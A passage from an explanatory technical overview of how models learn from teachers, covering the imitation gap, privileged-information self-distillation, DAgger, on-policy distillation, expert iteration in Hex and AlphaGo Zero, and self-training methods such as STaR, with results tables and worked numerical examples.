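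Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the best copy of it the imitation gap. If the student can represent every policy that depends only on what it sees, then perfect imitation gives

student's policy when it sees o = average of the teacher's policy over all the situations in which the student would see o.

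In the earlier example, the student learned 0.7 from soft labels of 0.9 and 0.5. Averaging was harmless there because the student only had to predict. But when a student has to act, the average of two good actions isn't always a good action.

In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the student can see only one step ahead. The sensible policy is to walk in one direction and turn round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher knows where the goal is, so a student that copies it moves left or right at random until it can see an end. That takes 81 steps on average, plus about 10 more to reach the goal. When they trained students in a two-dimensional version of this task, a teacher with the student's field of view produced a nearly optimal student, but performance fell sharply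 when the teacher could see even slightly further.

Learning from rewards after copying the teacher doesn't always repair the damage. In another of their tasks, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code that the student can find only by trial and error. One of the other doors, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give a penalty of 2. The teacher always opens the door with the reward of 2. The student can't see which door that is, so it learns from copying to pick among those doors at random, and may then never try the code.

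Their solution, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the student imitates the teacher in each situation. An auxiliary network is trained to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see. The weight on imitation is exp(−αD), where D is the KL divergence between the teacher's policy and that prediction and α is a constant. Reinforcement learning gets the remaining weight. On the door task, ADVISOR reached the best possible average reward of 1, compared with 0 for reinforcement learning, −0.59 for imitation and −0.17 for standard mixtures of the two. In a simulated house where the agent had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time after a tenth of the training, compared with 54.7 per cent for reinforcement learning and 35.5 per cent for imitation. On the harder task of finding a named object, ADVISOR was well ahead early in training, but reinforcement learning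 had a slightly higher success rate by the end.

### When is it safe to copy an informed teacher?

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that copying the teacher can fail even with unlimited data. They construct problems with a single decision, two hidden states and two possible observations, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The copied policy earns almost (1 − γ)/4 less reward than the best one, where γ measures how well an observation reveals the state. If γ is 0.2, the gap is almost 0.2.

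They also give a condition under which copying is safe. The first observation must determine the first hidden state, and each later state must follow from the previous state, the action taken and the new observation. A student that remembers its history can always work out what the teacher sees. Under this condition, the numbers of training episodes and computing steps needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the chance that the student misjudges the state at any point is at most ε, its total reward falls by at most ε times the number of steps.

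The averaging formula implies a second safe case, in which the teacher acts the same way in all situations the student can't tell apart. For example, a teacher that looked through the window before opening a door, even though it didn't need to, would be safe to copy.

Mathematics problems satisfy Cai and colleagues' condition, at least formally, because the question determines the answer. But a student that hasn't yet worked out the answer is in much the same position as one that lacks the information. A teacher given the solution can state the result without deriving it, while the student still has to do the derivation.

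### One model as both teacher and student

Language models can use privileged information without a separate teacher, because the same model behaves differently when its prompt contains a solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses this in a method called on-policy self-distillation. One training step works as follows:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives the problem, a reference solution and the student's attempt. Its prompt asks for a new solution, but it writes nothing. It only gives its probabilities for the next token at each position in the attempt.
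3. The training program computes the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities at every position.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce the average divergence and leaves the teacher unchanged.

Suppose the student has written "17 × 4 =" and gives 68 a probability of 0.6 and 58 a probability of 0.4. The teacher, which can see the solution, gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The teacher's distribution diverges from the student's by 0.48 bits, and training to reduce this divergence should make the student more likely to write 68. The same human-written solution can guide many attempts, so if this works as intended, it provides far more training signal than it would as text to copy.

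### How much does the solution add?

The student might improve even if its teacher had no solution to look at. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* by including a control in which the teacher saw no reference. Their dataset, AMPLE-MATH, contains 5,319 mathematics problems. Each solution comes in six versions, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, that all end in the same answer. They trained on 1,536 of the problems and tested on 384 others.

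The table shows how much Qwen3 1.7B improved after 100 training steps, from a starting accuracy of about 80 per cent. The figures are averages over one to four training runs.

| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing besides the problem | 0 | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.4 |
| The central idea | 76 | 2.2 |
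| The key steps | 284 | 2.8 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 |
| The full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

Even without any reference, the student achieved more than half of the largest gain. The polished solution added 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.4. But comparing six versions with the control makes it more likely that one will look better by chance, and the result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for this. On three mathematics competitions, the student improved by an average of about 4 points with no reference, but by only 2.3 with the full trace.

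A second model, SmolLM3 3B, gained more from the reference. After 50 steps, training with the full trace gave 2.0 points more than training without a reference. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students in this comparison had fallen below their starting accuracy, although the full trace made the drop smaller.

A teacher without a reference could still teach the student something because the two used the model in different modes. The teacher was in thinking mode, in which the model normally reasons at length before it answers, while the student wrote its training attempts without thinking. Tests then used thinking mode. With the same mode and prompt, teacher and student would have started out identical, so there would have been nothing to learn. The gains were largest on problems that the original model never solved in four attempts without thinking but solved 62 per cent of the time with it.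 So the training probably made existing ability easier to use. Most of the benefit didn't require anyone to supply a solution, which makes the control the more impressive result as a way to save human samples.

The method is also sensitive to how the student writes its attempts. When the Qwen student wrote long attempts in thinking mode during training, the gains turned into losses for all three references tested. The same happened to SmolLM3 with the full trace. The training signal also covered only the opening of these long attempts, so it isn't clear whether the losses came from the way the student wrote or from the partial coverage. Extending the signal to more of the attempt made no clear difference among students compared after the same number of steps.

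### Moving away from the informed teacher

In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in modes by turning thinking off for both teacher and student. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

Students trained only to minimise the KL divergence matched the teacher more closely but performed worse. For the smallest model, the average response shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and accuracy fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 per cent. This is probably because a teacher that has the solution doesn't need to explore or check. It gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", and a student that copies it stops checking its own work. Checking plays the same role here as looking through the window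 does in the door problem.

Yet on-policy self-distillation can also improve a model considerably. He and colleagues trace this to a technical detail of the original method. To keep training stable, it caps each token's contribution to the KL divergence, and a contribution above the cap no longer affects the student. Suppose the student's next word is "So" with probability 0.6 or "Wait" with probability 0.4, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The contribution from "So" is large and positive, so it exceeds the cap. The one from "Wait" is negative and still counts. He and colleagues show that the student is then in effect trained towards

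r(a) = Q × p(a) for a capped token, and q(a) + Q × p(a) for any other,

where p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities and Q is the teacher's total probability for the capped tokens. Here Q is 0.95, so the target for "So" is 0.57 and the target for "Wait" is 0.43. The teacher strongly prefers "So", but training makes the student slightly less likely to write it.

With a cap of 10⁻⁷, the students moved steadily away from the teacher, wrote longer responses and became more accurate. The largest model's accuracy rose from 26.3 to 49.6 per cent. AMPLE-MATH used a cap of 0.05. Many small disagreements fall below that, so its students may have moved away less or not at all.

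He and colleagues then deliberately moved the student away, using a target proportional to p²/q. In the example, this would cut the probability of "So" to 0.11. The table gives each student's highest accuracy on AIME 2024 during training, in per cent. In the last column, the teacher saw the solution to a different, randomly chosen problem.

| Student | Before training | Away from a teacher with the right solution | Away from a teacher with an irrelevant solution |
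|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.8 | 34.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.1 | 55.8 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.3 | 62.9 | 71.5 |

Irrelevant solutions worked at least as well as the right ones. Both kinds changed the teacher's probabilities similarly. Among tokens whose probabilities both shifted noticeably, more than 91 per cent moved in the same direction. Training on the reversed target has to stop in time. With the right solutions, by step 60 every response had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens and accuracy had dropped to zero. A gentler version of the same target, also used with the right solutions, raised the largest model's average over seven tests from 49.7 to 76.4 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for the capped method.

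The comparison between relevant and irrelevant solutions rests on one training run per model and 30 test problems, so the 8.6-point gap for the largest model is fewer than three problems. The researchers also picked the best point in each run using the same problems. Neither weakness is enough to explain gains of 25 to 45 points. But the models already had a thinking mode, which the researchers kept switched off, and longer responses may simply have restored some of the ability this mode provides.

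The paper's title also overstates what the experiments show. A student can improve by moving away from an informed teacher even if a better method could have passed on some of the teacher's knowledge. In AMPLE-MATH, replacing a polished solution or the key steps with those of another problem lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so relevance mattered there, though each comparison used a single training run. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) among studies that found useful training signals when the teacher's reference was missing or belonged to another problem.

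The experiment with a stronger teacher by He and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because it used ordinary distillation without a cap. A 4-billion-parameter model taught the 1.7-billion-parameter one, with and without access to the solutions. The student's average over seven tests rose from 35.6 to 53.6 per cent when the teacher was given only the problems, and to 51.2 per cent when it was also given the solutions. Almost all the benefit came from the teacher's greater ability, and access to the solutions slightly reduced the gain.

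### Where hints help

The results are much better in tasks where a model has to use software tools over many turns. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, studied the common situation where a strong model's developer lets others see its actions but not its reasoning. They gave the teacher a record of the actions DeepSeek V3.1 had taken to complete the same task, but did not give this record to the student.

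They tested two methods. The first combines on-policy self-distillation with reinforcement learning, rewarding the student for completing the task and penalizing it for differing from the teacher. In the second, called π-Distill, the informed teacher makes the attempts. Teacher and student share weights and learn together. The teacher learns to complete the task while staying close to what the student would do, and the student learns to act as the teacher does, but without the hint.

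The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen3 8B, averaged over three training runs. TravelPlanner has only 45 training tasks. The shop and airline tasks come from τ-Bench, which simulates customer service, and the models trained only on the shop tasks.

| Training method | TravelPlanner | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
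| Copying DeepSeek's actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill, teacher and student weighted equally | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |

Without a hint, the teacher and student in the self-distillation method would be identical, so the penalty would always be zero. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore the right control. Over that control, the hints added 10 points on TravelPlanner and 3 on the shop tasks. On TravelPlanner, π-Distill also beat a method that had access to DeepSeek's reasoning, and came close to DeepSeek's own score of 45.0 per cent.

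Several factors could explain why hints help more here than in mathematics. The student rarely completes these tasks by itself, so it can learn something new from a record of successful actions. It can also look up many facts with its tools, which narrows the imitation gap. The reward also discourages it from copying behaviour that works only for someone who has the hint. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

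The form of the hint mattered too. Penaloza and colleagues compared the full tool calls, the names of the tools alone, and a summary the model wrote itself. When π-Distill trained only the student's side, tool names alone worked best on the shop tasks, because they changed the teacher's behaviour least and so left a smaller gap between teacher and student. On-policy self-distillation usually did better with the full calls. Some hints at first made the teacher worse at the task, and it had to learn to use them before the student could learn from it. Model size also made a difference. On a separate set of search tasks, self-distillation improved the 8-billion-parameter model but made the 4-billion-parameter one considerably worse.

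### Showing the teacher less

If seeing a complete solution makes the teacher overconfident, an obvious fix is to show it only part of the solution. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that later versions of on-policy self-distillation kept the complete solution as the default without justifying it, and proposes varying how much of the solution the teacher sees.

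Zhang and colleagues' results give this idea only limited support. They cut the reasoning traces shown to the teacher down to their openings, which also removed the final answers. Students trained this way did no better in thinking mode than students trained with the complete traces, but they were about 8 to 11 points more accurate when they had to answer directly. However, students whose teacher saw no reference also beat the full-trace students by 10.8 points when answering directly, so a partial hint may help mainly because it does less harm than a complete one.

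## Why does it help to be corrected on one's own attempts?

A separate, stronger teacher can score a student's attempts, just as a copy of the student does in on-policy self-distillation. This can help because a student trained only on the teacher's work has no examples of how to recover from mistakes the teacher wouldn't make.

### How one slip leads to another

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a student trained on a teacher's demonstrations gets 1 per cent of steps wrong in situations the demonstrations cover. If it recovers at once from each mistake, it makes one mistake per run on average. But a mistake may put it in a situation that no demonstration covered. If its first mistake does this and it gets every later step wrong, it makes about 37 mistakes per run on average.

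Longer tasks make this much worse. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a student that never recovers makes about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and 19 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the damage. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general bound in 2010:

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + T²ε.

Here T is the number of steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the student's error rate in the situations the teacher reaches. In the 100-step example, T²ε is 100, so the bound doesn't rule out failure at every step.

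Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The student trains on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. The student attempts the task, and the teacher labels every situation the student reaches with the action it would have taken there.
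3. The student trains again on all the labels collected so far, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

After enough repetitions, at least one of the resulting students satisfies

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + uTε + a constant.

The error rate ε now refers to situations the students themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the penalty in the 100-step example is of order 1 instead of 100. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

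In one experiment, a person taught a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game. Training on more of the person's own laps did not improve the controller, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A student trained only on the program's games often got stuck against obstacles, while students trained on their own games learned to get free.

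The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the student read a word one letter at a time. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. A mistake on one letter affects only one of the inputs used to read the next, the identity of the previous letter, so errors have little chance to build up.

### Is the quadratic penalty inevitable?

The T² bound holds the error rate fixed while the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a student can avoid the quadratic penalty without any corrections under four conditions:

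- The student minimises cross-entropy, as language models do.
- Some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly.
- The student uses the same parameters at every step.
- The teacher always takes the same action in the same situation.

If the student is choosing among N possible policies and sees n demonstrations, then with probability 1 − δ it loses at most

8R ln(2N/δ) / n

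compared with the teacher, where R is the largest total reward the task offers. With R = 1, a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss below 0.1, whether each has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with the length and so does the number of demonstrations, but only in proportion.

The proof is about whole runs rather than single steps. Until their first disagreement, student and teacher face the same situations, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Training on whole demonstrations limits that chance however long the run is, so the error per step can't stay at 1 per cent as the task gets longer.

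A language model usually violates the last condition, because it picks its tokens at random. With one reward per answer, the loss still doesn't depend on the answer's length, but it shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. With a reward at every step, the loss can again grow quadratically with length. DAgger can't prevent this in general, because the same lower bound applies to students that receive corrections.

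Foster and colleagues found that longer runs increased the student's loss when it had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, but not in a walking simulation or an Atari game. The loss probably increased because longer sequences need a more complex network.

The second condition fails whenever the student is too small or too limited to copy its teacher. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that this limitation, not a shortage of demonstrations, is the main reason errors grow with the length of the task. Corrections can then help even on short tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the right second action is easy to learn and makes up for any first action. Corrections let the student succeed without learning the complicated pattern, which it would have to learn if it saw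 only demonstrations.

### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. As in self-distillation, the teacher gives its own probability for each token the student wrote. The penalty for a token is

log₂ (student's probability / teacher's probability),

and training makes tokens with a high penalty less likely. In the earlier example of "17 × 4 =", the student gave 68 and 58 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gave them 0.95 and 0.05. Writing 58 costs the student 3 bits, and writing 68 earns it 0.66. The average, weighted by how often the student writes each, is 0.80 bits, which is the reverse KL divergence.

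Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but usually gives one reward for a whole answer. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit and doesn't show where the mistake was. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and forgets that they melt. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases that start the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from what came before.

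Part of the benefit comes from this detailed feedback and part from the teacher's greater ability. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) removed the stronger teacher and had the model score its failed attempts while seeing one of its own correct answers. This beat reinforcement learning in all nine combinations of model and test, but by an average of only 1.6 points for the largest model. So detailed feedback alone probably explains only a small part of the larger gains below.

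### When do the student's own attempts matter?

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested Foster and colleagues' theory on language models. They improved a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled the improved model back into the original, which guaranteed that the student could represent its teacher. Training on the teacher's finished answers was enough for the student to match the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the teacher was a different and much stronger model, a student trained on its finished answers fell well short of it.

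Their explanation for the second case is that a teacher may rarely show the solutions its student could learn. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in one leap 99 per cent of the time and in small steps 1 per cent of the time, and the student can manage only the small steps. It then sees a useful demonstration once in a hundred. In general, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to

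C = the largest value of (best student's probability of an answer / teacher's probability of it),

which is 100 here. With on-policy distillation, the student writes the small steps itself, and the teacher only has to score them above the student's wrong answers. This works if the teacher's preferences agree with correctness among the answers the student can actually write.

A second explanation is that teachers make random mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that noise replaces each of the teacher's actions with probability η, and that the student should match the teacher without the noise. The number of demonstrations needed then grows as 1/(1 − η)ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. For 100 steps, that is a factor of 2.7 if η is 1 per cent, but about 38,000 if it is 10 per cent, because almost no demonstration is free of noise.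 When the teacher labels the student's own attempts, a bad label at one step doesn't disrupt later steps, and the number of attempts needed grows at most with the square of T.

In their experiments, on-policy training clearly beat training on finished answers when the teacher was noisy, and did about as well when it was not. But the noise was severe. On school-level mathematics problems, they sampled the teacher's answers at a temperature of 4.

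The two groups disagree about the case where the teacher is the student's own model after reinforcement learning. Sriraman and colleagues say on-policy distillation works better in practice here, but Zhang and colleagues found no advantage. Noise might explain the disagreement, since a well-trained teacher sampled in the normal way may make too few random mistakes for the advantage to show.

### How much does it save?

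Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 reasoning traces from another model, which brought its score on AIME 2024 to 60 per cent. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 training steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four attempts each. Lu estimated that reaching 70 per cent with more traces instead would have taken about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much additional computation as on-policy distillation. The multiple is 9 if the traces already exist and 30 if the computation needed to generate them is included.

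Lu extrapolated the result of the 2-million-prompt training, which no one ran, from smaller amounts of data. The extrapolation may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The comparison also leaves out the first 400,000 traces, which both routes need. Adding them to both sides, using Lu's figures, reduces the saving to a factor of about 3 to 4.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares correcting a model on its own attempts with reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't rely on extrapolation. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on a teacher's finished answers. AIME scores are percentages over 64 attempts per question, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

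| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's finished answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU time. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't need a way to check each answer, but it does need a strong teacher, whose training takes additional compute. On programming problems, however, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far less compute than distillation.

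Lu also trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled it back into the original model. The student matched its teacher in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. Like the similar figure from Liu and colleagues, this excludes the computation used to train the teacher by reinforcement learning. Lu suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that distillation can skip the search once a strategy has been found.

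In another run, Lu used a single prompt, a calculus problem about a limit. The student wrote 256 attempts in each of 20 steps, and after these 5,120 attempts it roughly matched its teacher on AIME. Reinforcement learning on one problem often just leads the model to memorise the answer. But with on-policy distillation, each attempt contains different intermediate text, and the teacher scores all of it. Many scored attempts therefore made up for using fewer prompts, as in the experiment by Hou and colleagues.

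On-policy distillation can also restore skills that other training has damaged. Lu trained an already capable Qwen3 model on a mixture of company documents and general chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83, and the document score rose further to 41.

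### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter student two teachers. The first was the same model after reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between them. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family that scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student didn't improve with this teacher.

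They then used the model improved by reinforcement learning as the student. When the teacher was the student's own earlier version, the student lost everything it had gained. Training on feedback from the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored higher than the student, also pulled the student back to its level before reinforcement learning. So on-policy distillation copies a teacher's behavior even where the student's is better.

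Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher helps only if it reasons in a way compatible with the student's and knows something the student doesn't. The first condition can be measured by how much the two models' lists of most likely next tokens overlap. This overlap rose from 72 to 91 per cent in the successful run and barely changed in the failed one. The second condition is harder to check in advance, because they infer that a teacher had nothing new to offer largely from its failure to help.

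Zhang and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average score on two AIME competitions rose from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent with the teacher that had received further reinforcement learning, but only to 27.1 per cent with the one that had not.

Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the unhelpful teacher's scores favoured the correct one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the helpful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancelled out, but they didn't test this. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) also attributes failures to vanishing learning signals.

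Long attempts can also make training unstable. Training worked best when Li and colleagues limited attempts to between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, the instability started with the last tokens of each attempt. To find out why, they had the teacher finish very long student attempts from various points. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000.

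DAgger's guarantee that corrections prevent errors from building up holds only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes, and after thousands of tokens of flawed reasoning the teacher often can't. But the test used only attempts longer than 16,000 tokens, which probably came from unusually hard problems.

The teacher can only score what the student writes, so on-policy distillation can't easily teach an approach that the student never tries. One remedy is to train the student on the teacher's finished text first. When Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 of the teacher's answers, on-policy distillation afterwards worked better than it did alone, and the advantage lasted throughout training. Lu's experiment and the Qwen3 comparison also began with finished text.

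### Could people give the same corrections?

DAgger's guarantee doesn't require the teacher to be a machine, and in the kart experiment the teacher was a person. That experiment needed little human time. At five steering decisions a second and about 1,000 per lap, 15 laps take about 50 minutes.

Language models need a great deal of feedback. Lu's main run involved about 308,000 attempts, or roughly 1.3 billion tokens, based on the computation Lu reports for the teacher. A person who judged one token a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 180 years. Spending five minutes on each attempt and marking only the first mistake would still take about 13 years. One AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do the teacher's share of the work in about 58 hours.

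Corrections also have to be fast, because the student keeps changing. Lu's student was updated 150 times, and people would have had to mark about 2,000 new attempts before each update. A teacher model adds little delay because it reads and scores finished attempts without writing anything. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), using three scoring models instead of one lengthened each training step by only 20 per cent, because most of each step went to generating the student's attempts.

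A machine's advantage over a person in correcting attempts therefore comes almost entirely from being cheaper and faster. The main exception is that a model gives a probability for every token, while a person would usually only point out a mistake or suggest a better step. A single correction from an expert could still be worth more than one from a model, especially where the available models are unreliable. But few projects could pay experts to correct hundreds of thousands of attempts, so people usually supply finished examples or an answer key instead.

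## How can a model learn from itself?

An answer key is enough to turn a model into its own teacher, as long as the model can make several attempts at each question. Suppose each independent attempt is right 20 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97.

A verifier that never makes mistakes can pick out a correct attempt, so about 97 per cent of questions yield a correct training example. The model wrote all these examples itself, but they are far more accurate than its usual answers. Training on them teaches it to solve in one attempt questions that used to take several.

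When a model trains on its own correct answers, the new information comes from the verifier that selects them. If 20% of the model's attempts are right, keeping only those moves the distribution of answers away from the model's own by a KL divergence of log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits per question. When the verifier is an answer key or a set of unit tests, that information came from whoever wrote it. Some checks need no outside information, such as confirming a factorisation by multiplying the factors, and the gain then comes from computation alone.

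The 97 per cent figure assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the model is right 39 per cent of the time on half of them and 1 per cent on the rest, its average is still 20 per cent, but only about 57 per cent of questions yield a correct example. At the same 20 per cent average, a verifier that accepts every right attempt and 10 per cent of the wrong ones produces a training set in which only 71 per cent of answers are right.

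### Search as the teacher

In a game, a model can improve on its first choice of move by looking ahead. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built a training loop called expert iteration on this idea. They applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. One round works as follows:

1. The student, a neural network, plays games against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
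2. The teacher, a search program, simulates thousands of continuations from each position to find a good move.
3. A new student trains to predict the teacher's choices.
4. The search program uses the new student to decide which moves to examine first, which makes it a stronger teacher for the next round.

Without the last step, a version of this method is the same as DAgger, where the teacher never improves. Iterated amplification has a similar loop, but its teacher is a person helped by copies of the model.

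The teacher can improve substantially. Search guided by a trained network won 97 per cent of games against the same search without one. Consulting the network halved the search speed, but unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent of games against its original version. Progress continues as long as search finds better moves than the network alone would choose and the next network can learn them.

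Anthony and colleagues also trained one network on the move the search chose and another on a soft label, the share of simulations the search devoted to each move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on soft labels was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57 per cent of games between them.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same approach for AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At every move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by these outputs. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B 0.3, but the search runs 320 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. The training targets are each move's share of the simulations,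 0.20 for A and 0.75 for B. The network also learns to predict the game's actual winner, so its estimates are trained on results decided by the rules of Go. To prevent a bad training step from producing a worse teacher, a new network replaced the one generating the games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against it.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on moves by human experts. This network predicted 60.4 per cent of expert moves correctly, more than AlphaGo Zero did, and was also better at predicting the winners of professional games. But AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

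The comparison with the human-trained network doesn't isolate the quality of the teacher's moves, because the human records provided hard labels and a fixed set of games, while self-play provided soft labels and new games throughout training. The self-play result does show that a model can reach superhuman strength without human games, although people still supplied the rules, the scoring system and the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the game.

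The student never fully caught up with its teacher. After a longer run with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but the network alone had a rating of 3,055. Even a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of games.

### From games to written reasoning

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the loop to language models. The researchers began with questions, their correct answers and a few worked examples. In each round, the model wrote reasoning and an answer for every question, and a program kept the responses with correct answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on these responses and used the fine-tuned model to write the next set.

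Questions that the model never answers correctly add no training data, so improvement eventually stops. For these questions, the researchers showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed this hint before training, which makes the method an early case of a teacher with privileged information.

They tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using word problems from GSM8K and five-option multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

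| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Correct answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| The model's own reasoning, without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| The model's own reasoning, with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, this brought GPT-J's accuracy close to the 73.0 per cent achieved by a model 30 times larger that was trained on answers alone. The method reduced the need for human-written explanations but still required human answers to all 9,741 training questions.

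A right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning when guessing succeeds one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues found that making the sampled attempts more varied increased how often bad reasoning reached the right answer by luck. On arithmetic, the intermediate steps the model learned to write eventually became meaningless.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested a similar loop on larger models and harder problems. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 programming problems from APPS. For each problem, the model wrote 32 mathematical solutions or 64 programs. The researchers discarded solutions that didn't match the answer key and programs that failed the tests, then kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. In each round, they fine-tuned the original model rather than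 the latest one, which preserved more of its ability on other tasks.

Fine-tuning on these solutions produced clearly better models than fine-tuning on the human solutions. Part of the advantage came from having several solutions per problem, so Singh and colleagues also ran a matched test on about 5,000 MATH problems, using either one human solution or one model-written solution for every problem. The model-written solutions still gave higher accuracy. The researchers suggest this is because the model-written solutions are closer to what the model would normally write, which agrees with the familiarity hypothesis.

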